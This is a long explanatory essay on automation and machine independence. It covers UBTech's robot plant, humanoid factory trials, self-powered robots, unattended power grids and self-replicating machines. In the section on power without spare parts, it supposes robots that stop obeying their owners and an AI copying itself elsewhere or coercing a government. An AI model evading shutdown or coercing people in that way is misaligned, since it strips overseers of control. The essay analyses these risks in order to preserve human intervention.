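UBTech, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, started production at a new plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, on 12 September 2026. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports a planned capacity of more than 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. People work at the plant too, although UBTech describes it as robots building robots.

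The company's own robots mostly move things. Two models, the Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2, unload pallets, stack goods, load equipment and carry materials around the plant. Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu* notes that both models have wheels instead of legs, and that specialised machines, collaborative arms and human workers still do most of the precise assembly. A finished humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws, and according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*, collaborative arms help workers drive them. At one robot every ten minutes, the plant and its suppliers together drive more than 200 screws a minute.

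The Latvian news site MixNews points out that UBTech has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do. The plant's opening is therefore weak evidence that robots can replace factory workers.

UBTech's figures of one robot every ten minutes and 10,000 a year are design targets, and the annual figure is well below what the line could make at that pace. Making 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, which is less than seven hours a day over 250 working days, or roughly one daily shift. Running around the clock all year, the line would make more than 52,000. UBTech may therefore be planning to run the plant for one shift a day, or it may be allowing for many stoppages. Demand could also limit output. The company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, which the line could make in about 154 hours.

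Ten minutes is also the interval between finished robots, not the time each one takes to build. 曹 (2026) reports in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, published on a Chinese state website, that every finished robot is tested for more than four hours. At full speed, the plant would need room to test at least 24 at once. An automated store holds another 112, about 19 hours of output. If no robots were shipped, the store would eventually fill and stop the line, much as a full store stops FANUC's.

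UBTech calls the plant the first of its kind, but Newsgd's *China's first automated humanoid robot line* describes a line in Foshan, also in southern China, that opened on 29 March with the same annual capacity of 10,000 robots. It produces one robot every 30 minutes, so it would have to run nearly 14 hours a day all year to reach that capacity. Newsgd reports that all 24 of the line's precision assembly processes are "fully digitalized", which may mean only that computers track and control them, so workers may still be doing some of the assembly by hand. The Chinese carmaker XPeng followed in October 2026 with a line for its IRON humanoid, but that line is too new to have a production record.

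Even if UBTech's robots did all the assembly, they would be putting together parts made by others. Sözcü lists batteries, motors, gearboxes, bearings and sensors among the components Chinese suppliers can provide. The plant's closure (the share of its own parts that it can make) would therefore still be low.

### Humanoids at work in other factories

The best-known trial of a humanoid robot in a car plant took place at BMW's factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot, Figure 02, was made by the American company Figure AI. It picked up metal parts and positioned them for welding. According to MixNews's account of the results BMW described in June 2026, the robot worked there for ten months of 2025 and helped produce more than 30,000 BMW X3s.

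That is about 140 cars per working day, assuming a five-day week, so the robot did useful work at a production plant's pace. But it performed a single operation, with rigid parts and a fixed destination. The number of cars also does not measure how often the robot dropped a part or needed help. A robot that needed a person once an hour and one that needed a person once a month could both have contributed to 30,000 cars, but only the second could run without someone standing by.

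Agibot, another Chinese robot maker, ran a trial from 23 to 28 June 2026. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) says the company's main model worked around the clock on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology in Nanchang. This was a harder test of endurance than a daytime demonstration, but it was far shorter than the BMW trial, and the Shanghai government describes it as a validation of a prototype.

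Earlier versions of UBTech's Walker robot have worked in the factories of several carmakers, including BYD and Geely, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. UBTech wants the Walker to reach 80% of human productivity by 2027, but MERICS says the company still has to solve problems with dexterity, motion control and multipurpose hands.

The current model, the Walker S2, can change its own battery. Even at 80% of human speed, it would do as much as two people on eight-hour shifts if it worked 20 hours a day. The harder question is whether it could do the whole job, because longer hours can make up for slow work but not for being unable to do a task such as fitting a cable.

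Cables are a major reason car plants still employ so many people. Robots are good at welding and painting a car body because the body is rigid and arrives in a known position. A wiring harness, the bundle of cables that connects a car's electrical parts, changes shape whenever something touches it. A worker has to feed it through gaps in the body, often without seeing the far end, and push each connector until it clicks. To do this, a robot would need to track the harness as it bends and judge by touch whether each connector is in.

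Fitting the interior causes similar trouble. Seats, carpets and trim have to go through the door openings of a nearly finished car without scratching it, and some of these parts bend. The next car on the line may also have different options. A person copes by looking, feeling and trying again at a slightly different angle, but the specialised machines that work well elsewhere in the plant need every job to be the same.

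Gartner and Warburg nevertheless forecast a dark car plant by 2030. One such plant would fulfil the forecast, even if most car plants still had thousands of workers. The dark plant's owner could make automation easier by designing a car for it, with fewer and shorter cables and interior parts that robots could fit before the body is closed. Technicians would probably still visit the plant, as they do at FANUC.

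### The last few per cent of a job

These factories fit Lee's point, from his debate with Cotra, that the last 1% to 5% of a job can keep people necessary. If a worker operates one machine and a robot takes over 95% of the job, the worker can look after 20 machines. At 99%, the worker can look after 100. Each product then takes 95% or 99% less labour, but all the machines eventually stop if the worker leaves.

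A factory's level of automation is therefore a poor measure of how much it depends on people. Even with 81% automation, Xiaomi's factory could lose all its output if everyone left, because nobody would load the components. The loss also depends on how long people stay away. DS3 might lose nothing over a 72-hour weekend but nearly everything over the following month.

IBM's difficulty was that the last few jobs were too small to justify the cost of automating them. Cotra's answer, general-purpose robots, would address this. Suppose a factory has ten such jobs, each taking half an hour a day. Ten specialised machines would each stand idle 98% of the time, but one versatile robot could do all ten jobs in five hours. Its maker could also spread the cost of developing it over thousands of factories with different odd jobs. If Cotra is right, the last 5% might disappear much more suddenly than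 the history of factory automation suggests, because the same robot would suit many of the remaining jobs at once.

The humanoids now in factories only partly support her view. They carry materials in Liuzhou and load metal parts in Spartanburg, jobs that people used to do between other machines and that ought to suit a general-purpose robot. But these jobs are regular, and engineers can plan them in advance. Much of the work that remains at FANUC and Xiaomi is irregular, such as finding a defect nobody has seen before or working out why a machine has stopped. General-purpose robots would also break down, adding to the repair work unless they could repair one another.

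Lee's argument is stronger for today's robots, while Cotra's prediction is about better ones. Longer trials would help show who is right. MixNews suggests that buyers of UBTech's robots will want to know how long a useful shift lasts, how often the robot needs help and what its maintenance costs. If robots began to need help much less often while taking on more varied work, that would be good evidence for Cotra. If they still needed help as often with each new job, Lee's last few per cent could keep people in factories for a long time.

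## Self-powered robots and unattended power supply

The robots at UBTech, BMW and FANUC all run on electricity from grids that people operate. If the grid failed, the fixed arms would stop at once and the humanoids would stop within hours, even if they needed little help with their work. Robots could do without people for energy only if they could collect their own or draw on power plants that can run unattended.

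### Robots that change their own batteries

UBTech announced on 17 July 2025 that its Walker S2 could replace its own battery without switching off, according to EyeShenzhen's *Walker S2 swaps its own battery without powering down* (2025). The robot carries two batteries, so it can run on one while its arms replace the other at a swap station. UBTech says a swap takes no more than three minutes and that the robot chooses between swapping and charging based on how urgent its work is.

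Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Atlas humanoid, also claims that battery swaps take under three minutes and that a battery lasts four hours in typical use. Electronics For You's *Humanoid Robot Swaps Batteries Autonomously to Cut Downtime* gives a battery life of about two hours under heavy loads.

Swapping batteries instead of recharging them gives a robot a few more hours of work a day. Figure AI's newest humanoid, Figure 03, recharges. According to Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, its 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery lasts five hours at peak performance and charges at 2 kilowatts, so a full charge takes at least 69 minutes. A robot that alternated between five hours of work and a 69-minute charge could work about 19 and a half hours a day. With four-hour batteries and three-minute swaps, it could work more than 23 and a half hours.

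These are the makers' own figures, and a single successful swap is weak evidence that a robot can work unattended for months. A robot with a four-hour battery would make about 2,200 swaps a year. If 99.9% of them succeeded, a fleet of 100 robots would still have a failed swap every day or two, and someone would have to fix it. Customers have only begun to find out how often swaps fail. MERICS reports that Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2s for its chip plants and that Airbus, which agreed to buy some in 2026, calls the work an "early concept testing phase".

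Batteries also wear out. A robot that worked around the clock on five-hour batteries would get through nearly five full charges a day. If each battery lasted 1,500 charges (an assumption for illustration), somebody would have to make the robot a new one about every ten months.

Like a robot vacuum, a Walker S2 or an Atlas is therefore energy autonomous only in a loose sense. Boston Dynamics advertises that its charger works from an ordinary 110- or 220-volt supply, which is convenient for a factory owner but leaves the robot dependent on whoever runs the grid.

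### Robots that live off the sun and the sea

A few machines collect energy in the field and have run on it for months. The Zephyr is a solar-powered aircraft made by AALTO, a subsidiary of Airbus. It flies in the stratosphere, above the weather, and charges its batteries by day to stay up at night. According to AALTO's *Zephyr sets world record for longest continuous flight*, the aircraft took off from Kenya on 20 February 2025 and flew for 67 days, 6 hours and 52 minutes. During the flight it tested equipment that would let an aircraft serve as a mobile phone mast.

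The flight ended when the aircraft had to ditch in the Indian Ocean. The company was still investigating the cause when Aerospace America interviewed its managers. They want flights to last 200 days. Zephyr has a wingspan of 25 metres but weighs only 70 kilograms. The light structure and large wing let it run on solar power, but they also make it fragile. Its predecessor crashed in 2022 after 64 days, when it hit severe turbulence while descending.

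Airships also need to store enough energy for the night. Sceye, an American company, says its solar airship did so every night of a flight that began on 25 March 2026 and lasted more than 12 days. The airship travelled 6,400 miles and held its position over chosen places for more than 88 hours.

A machine at sea can propel itself with wave motion, using almost no onboard power. The Wave Glider, from the Boeing subsidiary Liquid Robotics, has a float on the surface and a second part below it. The water moves more at the surface than it does deeper down, and the vehicle turns the difference into forward motion, typically at 1.3 knots, slower than walking pace. Solar panels run the electronics. Liquid Robotics' *The Wave Glider*, a data sheet from 2019, gives an average continuous supply of 5 to 20 watts, enough for sensors, navigation and a radio. The vehicle can stay at sea for up to a year,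 but the company recommends maintenance every four to six months.

Low power usually means slow work. The Engineer's *The rise of the energy autonomous robot* compares the solar-powered Mars rover Opportunity, which took years to drive 30 kilometres, with the crew of Apollo 17, who covered more than 34 kilometres on the Moon in three days.

### Robots that eat

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England have tried to build robots that run on food, partly because sunlight is not available in a sewer or a mine. Their first robot, in 2000, could catch slugs but could not get enough energy from them. They then turned to microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria digest organic matter and release electrons to an electrode.

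EcoBot-I (2002) ran on sugar that people injected. EcoBot-II (2004) had eight fuel cells, each loaded with a dead fly. Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues report that it ran for 12 days, and that about every 14 minutes it had stored enough energy to move towards a light, take the temperature and transmit the reading, after which it stopped to recharge.

Both robots needed people to feed them. *Microbial fuel cells*, a review of the technology, therefore calls EcoBot-III, from 2010, the first self-sustainable robot. *EcoBot-III*, by Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues, describes a robot with an artificial digestive system, designed to collect its own food and water. It moved along a steel track in a heated enclosure, between a supply of wastewater and a supply of tap water. One pump carried the digested food to 48 fuel cells, and another pushed out the waste once a day. The robot ran for seven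 days, until one of its pumps broke.

The Engineer gives the output of each cell as "50W", which must be a misprint for 50 microwatts, since 48 cells at 50 watts each would produce more power than a kettle needs. At 50 microwatts each, the whole set produces about 2.4 milliwatts. The robot could power its own movement from its food, but it used all of that energy to get its next meal and had none left for useful work. It also relied on people, who had built the enclosure and supplied the food.

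Later work has made the cells smaller and more numerous, but *Becoming Sustainable, The New Frontier in Soft Robotics* concludes that they deliver too little power for strong electric motors and are better suited to soft or lightweight robots. In January 2026, *Bioelectricity harvesting from microorganism* still described the lack of a compatible, long-lasting and renewable power source as a central obstacle for very small robots.

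Burning food releases its energy much faster than digesting it with bacteria. This was the idea behind the Energetically Autonomous Tactical Robot (EATR), which two small American companies began developing with money from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. EATR was to find wood, grass or paper, cut it up with a saw on a robotic arm and burn it in a furnace. The heat would drive an engine that charged a battery. Biodiesel Magazine's *Biomass robot project progresses* reports that in the first stage the furnace made enough steam for a 16-horsepower engine. That is about 12 kilowatts, or five million times the output of EcoBot-III.

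EATR became famous in July 2009, when Fox News and other outlets reported that it could get energy from human bodies, a use its makers had never proposed. The companies replied that "this robot is strictly vegetarian" and that desecrating the dead is a war crime, according to Popular Science's *Darpa's Self-Feeding Sentry Robot is Not a Man-Eater, Company Protests* (2009). Harry Schoell, who ran the engine company, said that feeding robots on people was "not our mission".

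The alarm was also premature. Scientific American's *Biomass-Fueled Robot to Chow Down On Veggies, Not People, Makers Insist* explains that the first stage had only required the developers to develop the concept in more detail. They still had to work out how the robot would tell plants from other things, pick them up and break them into pieces. Even in the planned demonstration, according to *EATR* by the lead company, Robotic Technology Inc., the engine would charge the battery for the sensors, computers and arm but would not drive the vehicle, which might not move at all.

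| Machine | Source of energy | Power | What the power can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoBot-III | Microbes digesting wastewater | About 0.002 watts | Move the robot to its next meal |
| Wave Glider | Sunlight (waves move the vehicle) | 5 to 20 watts on average | Run sensors, navigation and a radio |
| Figure 03 | A battery charged from the mains | About 460 watts at peak performance | Walk, lift and carry for five hours |
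| EATR | Burning plants | About 12,000 watts from the engine, as planned | Run the sensors, computers and arm, and in later versions the vehicle |

### What a humanoid would need

The 460-watt figure for Figure 03 comes from dividing its 2.3 kilowatt-hours by five hours. Humanoids use much less when they stand still. *Stay Seated* (2026), a study of robots that move around on office chairs, found that a smaller humanoid drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting, measured for a minute in each posture.

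Suppose a robot draws 460 watts around the clock and gets all its energy from solar panels. A good panel produces about 200 watts per square metre in full sun, but perhaps 40 watts in a sunny place when averaged over nights, clouds and low sun. The robot would need 11.5 square metres of panel, roughly the area of a parking space. To run through fourteen hours with little or no sun, it would also need 6.4 kilowatt-hours of storage, nearly three of Figure's batteries.

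A humanoid cannot carry that much panel. Its whole surface is about two square metres, like a person's, and at best half of it faces the sun. One square metre would supply 40 watts on average, which is less than the robot in *Stay Seated* used just to sit down. If the robot could switch off completely whenever it wasn't working, 40 watts would power about two hours of work a day. Robotic Technology similarly concluded that sunlight alone could not power most ground vehicles. Zephyr can run on sunlight because it weighs as much as a person but has a 25-metre wing to hold its panels.

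Fueling robots with plants would also be difficult. EATR's developer estimated that generating a kilowatt-hour would take 3 to 12 pounds of dry vegetation, according to Biodiesel Magazine's *Biomass-based robot to feed, power itself*. A humanoid working all day uses about 11 kilowatt-hours, so it would have to find and burn between 15 and 60 kilograms of dry plants. It would also use some of that energy searching for them.

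But the robot doesn't need to carry its panels. It could walk back to a rack of charged batteries beside a small solar array, and many robots could share the same array. A thousand humanoids would need 11,500 square metres (1.15 hectares) of panels, plus the gaps between rows. The difficulty of energy autonomy therefore lies more in the power supply they return to than in the robots themselves.

AI systems need far more energy for their computers than for their robots. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 217,000 humanoid robots working at full capacity. On the same assumptions, the data centre would need 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels and about 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage to run through each night.

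### Power plants with nobody on site

Many power plants already run with nobody on site most of the time. Wind and solar farms have no fuel to handle, and operators in a distant control room can watch hundreds of them. Many small hydroelectric stations and most substations (the sites where the grid changes voltage and switches lines on and off) also work this way. An operator can open or close a circuit breaker at a substation from another city.

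Some power plants can run unattended, as a dark factory does at the weekend. People still deliver fuel to the plants that burn it, repair turbines, clear fallen trees from lines, test safety equipment and replace transformers. Staff at the larger plants watch for faults that automatic controls might miss, and others plan which plants will run the next day.

Generators on a grid also have to supply almost exactly as much power as customers use at every moment, and the voltage has to stay within limits in every region. Automatic controls make most of the adjustments needed. If conditions drift too far, generators and lines disconnect to prevent damage, which can shut down the grid.

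### Restarting Spain and Portugal

This happened in Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. Bialek (2026) reports that 55 million people lost power and calls it Europe's largest blackout since Italy's in 2003. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by the association of European grid operators, ENTSO-E, attributes it to many interacting causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. Rising voltage caused generators in Spain to disconnect, and more generators followed. According to Power Magazine, the collapse was complete about five seconds after the first large generator was lost. No human operator could have stopped it in that time, but people then worked for the rest of the day and most of the night to restore power.

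Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power plants need electricity to start, and their pumps, fans and control systems normally get it from the grid. A few plants can start without grid power, which engineers call a black start. CleanTechnica's *From Darkness to Light* (2025) explains that hydroelectric plants are especially suitable because they need only a small battery or a diesel generator to start. Large batteries can also provide a black start.

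Once the first plant is running, operators connect it to a nearby line and add some customers. They must balance supply and demand while they use its power to start another plant. This creates a small working grid, called an island. Operators build several islands, synchronize them and join them together. If they add too many customers at once, an island can collapse and they have to begin again.

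Portugal's grid operator restarted the network from the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant, which brought power back to parts of Greater Porto, and from the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric plant, according to Industrial News' *Power being restored to Portugal and Spain*. Spain had eight separately powered islands by 15:30. Some of the first black starts failed and certain lines disconnected repeatedly, according to Power Peak Digest. Enlit reports that the Spanish operator had restored about a fifth of demand by 19:37, seven hours after the collapse. Portugal's transmission system was fully restored at 00:22. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, says all its substations had power by 04:00 and 99.95% of demand was back by 07:00.

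McGuinness, of the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States, told Power Magazine that the operators had to find out what was available, operate breakers, carry out the switching and send crews to sites. Software could in principle do most of this from a control room. The crews are harder to replace, because somebody has to go to the site if a diesel generator at a hydroelectric plant fails to start or a breaker jams.

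Spain and Portugal also had help from neighbours whose grids were still working. ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, credits the connections with France and Morocco as well as hydroelectric plants in *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025). If unattended grids failed everywhere, no neighbour could help. This blackout was also relatively easy to recover from, since it began with generators disconnecting rather than with a storm that brought down hundreds of pylons. Repairing storm damage takes vehicles, cranes, new cable and people who can improvise.

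People also had to work out what had gone wrong. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first of its kind in Europe, and the panel of 49 experts it set up took ten months to produce a final report. Digital Substation's summary says the panel still couldn't fully reconstruct the oscillations in the last minutes, because the grid had too few of the sensors that take precisely timed readings. The summary also lists black-start tests at least every three years among the panel's critical recommendations. A grid that restarted itself without this work could fail again in the same way.

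An AI system might be better than people at diagnosing problems and running the control room. Grid operators have reason to give it those jobs, because a faster restart saves money and perhaps lives. The AI could then end up making the decisions in the control room while human crews do the physical work.

### Robots that build power plants

Robots have also begun to do some of the physical work. The American power company AES has developed a robot called Maximo that lifts heavy solar panels and sets them on their frames, and Built Robotics makes a machine that drives the steel posts into the ground. Drones inspect solar farms with thermal cameras, since a faulty panel often runs hotter than its neighbours.

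Robots are well suited to building solar farms, as they are to building car bodies, because the parts are rigid and each job repeats thousands of times. Human crews still prepare the site, supply the machines and connect the cables, which are as hard for robots to handle here as in a car. A drone can find a faulty panel but cannot replace it. If robots did all the lifting, the farm would go up faster but would still produce no power until electricians wired it.

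Microreactors are small nuclear reactors, and some of their designers hope to run them with very few people on site. The American company Westinghouse has designed one called eVinci, which would produce about five megawatts and run for eight years or more without new fuel. Five megawatts could keep nearly 11,000 humanoid robots working. Remote operators might supervise many such reactors at once.

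A reactor designed to run with few staff would still depend on people. A specialised plant has to make the fuel, and a licensed company has to deliver the reactor and take it away. Regulators would also have to agree to let it run with nobody on duty nearby. Until such reactors have run commercially for years, their low staffing is a design goal, just as UBTech's 10,000 robots a year is a production goal.

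### How long the lights would stay on

People disagree about how long a grid would last without staff partly because they have different kinds of power plant in mind. Nobody has tested this on a working grid, so the table gives rough estimates based on how each kind of plant works, assuming that all the staff leave at once and nothing unusual happens.

| Power supply | What would probably fail first | Rough time without people |
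|---|---|---|
| National grid | An imbalance or fault that automatic controls cannot correct | Hours to days, perhaps weeks |
| Coal plant | The supply of coal from the yard to the boiler | A day or two |
| Gas plant | The plant's connection to the grid, or pressure in the gas pipeline | Days to weeks |
| Nuclear plant | Its connection to the grid, followed by an automatic shutdown | Days to months |
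| Hydroelectric plant | The water intake, which debris can block, or a fault that needs a manual reset | Weeks to months |
| Off-grid solar panels and batteries | Electronics, then batteries | Years, with falling output |

The first row limits most of the others. Even a hydroelectric plant in perfect condition disconnects when the grid around it collapses, because it has nowhere to send its power. It could then supply a small area if someone had set it up to do so. Most wind and solar farms also shut down, because they need a working grid to follow.

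Changes in demand could also exceed what the grid's automatic controls can handle. If the staff left but everyone else stayed, the evening peak might arrive with too few plants running. If everyone died, factories and homes would gradually stop using power, and the grid would have too much.

Off-grid solar units avoid these problems, and when one fails the others keep working. Suppose an AI population ran on 1,000 independent solar units, and each year 5% of the working ones failed and were not repaired. About 600 would still work after ten years. To have full power for the whole decade, an owner could build about 1,670 units at the start. Spare capacity can therefore replace repairs for years, but it raises the upfront cost.

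Moving machines have run unattended for much shorter periods. A broken pump stopped EcoBot-III after a week, Zephyr has not flown for more than 67 days, and the Wave Glider's makers want to inspect it twice a year. A solar farm might therefore outlast several generations of the robots it charges. Roberts (2023), in *Our future could be full of undying, self-repairing robots*, adds that most proposed solutions for long-lived robots have only worked in laboratories, generally at tiny scales.

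### Power without spare parts

Robots with their own power supply would still depend on people for spare parts, but withholding parts would stop them more slowly than cutting off their electricity. If 1,000 humanoids stopped obeying their owner and charged from the grid, the power company could stop them within about five hours by cutting their power from a control room. If they had their own solar panels, people would have to stop selling them parts and wait for them to break down. If half of the working robots failed each year, 125 would still be running after three years, and more if they took parts from the broken ones.

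The delay matters most in a conflict that would be decided in weeks. Over ten years, people who control the supply of parts could probably stop the machines by withholding them. But if an AI system needed only a month to copy itself elsewhere or frighten a government into a deal, batteries that failed after two years would not stop it. The delay would also help a human owner defy a court order or a blockade. Stocks of spare parts lengthen the delay, and they are cheaper and less conspicuous than a factory that makes them.

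People can't shut down a data centre that generates its own power by cutting off its grid supply, which is the simplest way to intervene and takes the fewest people and the least courage. They could still cut cables, block communications or walk in and switch things off, since a site with 2.5 square kilometres of panels can't be hidden or moved. Governments could preserve a simple way to cut the power by requiring large AI sites to have a disconnection switch that the site's own software cannot override, whether the power comes from the grid or from the site's own panels.

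## Machines that repair and copy themselves

Robots with their own power supply would eventually stop for lack of spare parts unless they could make them. A group of machines that could make and fit all its own parts, including those of the machines that make the parts, could also build a second group. Complete self-maintenance is therefore almost the same ability as self-replication. A factory that can replace a tenth of its machinery each year could make a full copy of itself in ten years if nothing in the original wore out.

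### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) recounts a common argument that this is impossible. According to the argument, a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end.

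Von Neumann's solution, as *From Idea to Reality* explains, was a machine with three working units and a tape:

- The constructor builds whatever machine a tape describes.
- The copier duplicates a tape without interpreting it.
- The controller runs the other two units in the right order.
- The tape describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

The machine uses its tape twice. The constructor first follows the tape's instructions to build a new constructor, copier and controller, which have no tape yet. The copier then duplicates the tape symbol by symbol, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and switches it on. The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the copier duplicates the symbols without interpreting them.

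If the machine only followed the tape, its offspring would have no description and could not reproduce, and if it only copied the tape, it would make no machines. Living cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins and copy it for the next generation. Copying also passes on errors on the tape, so if one changes the design of a gripper, every later generation gets the new gripper.

Von Neumann described one version of the machine informally, as a device that moves through a "sea" of spare parts, picking them up one at a time until it finds the right one. He began a mathematical version, on a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states, but died before he finished it. Pesavento describes a working version on such a grid in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*.

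This work shows that self-replication is logically possible, but the sea of parts leaves out most of the engineering. NASA illustrates the problem with a row of robots that are each complete except for a fuse. The first robot puts a fuse into its neighbour, which starts working. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but whoever built the row did nearly all the work.

### Closure and the lunar factory

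A replicator's closure is the share of its own needs that it supplies, which is very low for the robot with the fuse. NASA's study, written at a summer workshop in 1980, applied the idea to a factory on the Moon. A rocket would deliver a "seed" factory weighing 100 tonnes. Its robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate the elements, and other machines would make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. Within a year of starting work, the seed would produce 100 tonnes of its own components, enough for a copy.

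The study examines whether such a factory could achieve closure of matter, energy and information, and treats parts as a separate problem.

| Kind of closure | What the system must do for itself | A gap that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Matter | Obtain and process every material it contains | An element that is missing from the local soil |
| Parts | Make every component, including those of its tools | A bearing that none of its machines can make |
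| Energy | Generate enough power in the right form | Too few solar cells to run the copy |
| Information | Direct every step of the work | A fault that only an engineer on Earth can diagnose |

A factory that copies itself also has to make enough of each part quickly enough. A factory that contains 200 motors but makes only 100 a year needs two years to copy itself, however fast it makes everything else.

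The seed mass and the replication time were both assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes partly because rockets could plausibly deliver it and partly because some of the equipment would not work well if it were much smaller. It chose a replication time of one year as a "strawman", or provisional figure. The team then estimated that such a factory would need between 63 and 146 tonnes of equipment. That is consistent with the assumed mass, but the team called its numbers crude estimates.

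For materials, the team calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. A design that used only 18 chemical elements could get all of them from 45 kilograms of soil, while one that used the 84 elements American industry uses would need 2,984 kilograms. But in both cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms was enough for 90% closure. NASA concluded that it might be cheaper to bring the last 5% to 10% from Earth. Even complete closure of materials would not be enough, since a factory with plenty of silicon would still need instructions for turning it into a chip.

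Another difficulty is that making a new part may require a new tool, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with a list of 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires an average of 0.5 new kinds. The list grows by 500, then 250, and so on, until it levels off at 2,000. If the average is 0.9, the list levels off at 10,000. If it is one or more, the list grows forever. The world economy shows that the list can be finite, since people and machines together make every machine in it. The study did not determine how small such an economy could be.

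The study's best-known closure figure, 90% to 96%, comes from earlier work on space factories that do not copy themselves. One such design, on the National Space Society's website, would produce about 100,000 tons of satellite components a year, of which 4,400 tons would come from Earth because the Moon lacks the material or the component is too difficult to make in space. Assembling the satellites would take another 3,400 tons of components from Earth, so the Moon would supply roughly 90% of a finished satellite. This estimate is for satellites, so it is not evidence that a factory could make 90% of itself.

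Later designers proposed starting with low closure and raising it in stages. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) describes a model in which people land as little as 12 tonnes of equipment on the Moon over about 20 years and operate it remotely at first. The industry then makes more and more of its own parts until it needs nothing from Earth. This approach avoids having to design a complete replicator in advance, but the last few parts would still be the hardest to make.

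### Why closure by mass is misleading

Suppose a 100-tonne factory has 96% closure by mass, so each copy needs 4 tonnes from outside. After ten doublings, one factory has become 1,024. The 1,023 new factories needed 4,092 tonnes of outside supplies, about 160 lorry loads. On these numbers the factories look nearly independent, since they made about 98,000 tonnes themselves.

Now suppose the factory can make everything except chips, and each copy needs one kilogram of them. Closure by mass is then 99.999%, but none of the 1,023 copies would work without the chips, which weigh about a tonne in total.

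NASA called such imports "vitamin parts" and gave microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. Of these, chips weigh the least but take the most industry to make. The 1980 design allowed about three tonnes for equipment to make electronics, but a single ASML machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs more than 150 tonnes, and building it depends on thousands of suppliers and their skilled workers. A replicator with simple controllers could use older kinds of chip, which are much easier to produce, but one run by advanced AI could do so only if the AI ran on better chips elsewhere.

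Chips are so light that a smuggler could carry enough for 20 factories in a suitcase. Stockpiling them would be of limited help, because the first ten doublings in the number of factories use about a tonne of chips and the eleventh uses another tonne. Twice the stock therefore allows only one more doubling. For this reason, the number of copies a system could make after its outside supplies stopped is a more informative measure than the percentage of its own mass that it can make.

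### What machines have copied so far

The best-known attempt at a self-copying machine is RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at the University of Bath in England, began developing in 2005. By 2008 his team had a working copy whose plastic parts came from another RepRap. The printer could make about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People supplied the motors, circuit boards, metal rods and plastic, and put the copy together.

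RepRap spread because people wanted 3D printers. Its design was free to use, and hobbyists built thousands. But many of the cheap printers that followed have moulded or metal parts, which are quicker to make in bulk than printed ones. A company that sells machines has little reason to spend money on making them able to produce their own parts when it can buy those parts.

Researchers at Columbia University tried to make robots that grow. In *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), a robot may receive energy and ready-made modules but no other outside help. Each module is a motorised bar with a magnet at each end. It weighs 280 grams, extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and contains more than $200 of materials.

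The main experiment began with six separate modules. Three joined into a triangle and three into a star, and the two shapes then combined. The combined robot crawled off a ledge and used an obstacle to fold itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh module as a walking stick, which let it move down a slope over 66% faster. In another test, a robot dropped a module with a simulated dead battery and replaced it with one it had found.

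A person controlled the modules from a keyboard in all the physical experiments. The team needed dozens of attempts to get the first tetrahedron, adjusting the obstacle and the carpet as it went. No tetrahedron formed in 2,000 simulated runs with random movements. Wyder and colleagues argue by extrapolation that one would have formed eventually.

In the test that came closest to replication, a finished robot reached down through a slot and lifted a flat arrangement of modules so that they could connect into a new tetrahedron. This worked in three of ten attempts after the last change to the set-up. The robots had a sea of parts much like von Neumann's, and a person did the work of the controller and the tape. No robot made a module, so their closure of parts was zero.

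Other robots have repaired themselves in more limited ways. Roberts describes a robot in Japan that tightened one of its own screws with a screwdriver in 2019, and a soft robot in Belgium that walked away a few minutes after someone had stabbed it six times in the leg, because its skin had healed. Neither robot could have made itself a new motor, and Roberts points out that the screwdriver method works only if the robot doesn't need the damaged part to make the repair.

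Software can now do some of the design work. In 2023 a team that included Sam Kriegman of Northwestern University reported a program that designed a walking robot in 26 seconds on a laptop. People then moulded the robot in rubber and pumped air into it to make it move. Such programs help with closure of information. They might also help with closure of parts by redesigning a machine to need fewer kinds of component, just as the 18-element lunar factory needed far less soil than the 84-element one. So far, automated design has advanced much further than automated manufacture of the designs.

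### Machines as an invasive species

A replicator might not need to be intelligent to be dangerous. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that people worry too much about superintelligence and too little about agency, the capacity to make independent, self-interested decisions. In his view, living things have agency because they must capture energy to maintain and reproduce themselves. Agency evolved in bacteria and insects long before human intelligence did. A machine that sought energy and made its own replacements could do widespread harm, as smallpox and zebra mussels have done.

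Hossaini's evidence is that simple systems can do surprisingly capable things. Bees can solve counting tasks by the way they fly past a target, without any concept of number. In 1998 a crude robot with a small neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. These examples make it plausible that a replicator could get by with a simple controller, but they do not show that a machine could make its own replacements. Hossaini says little about how one would.

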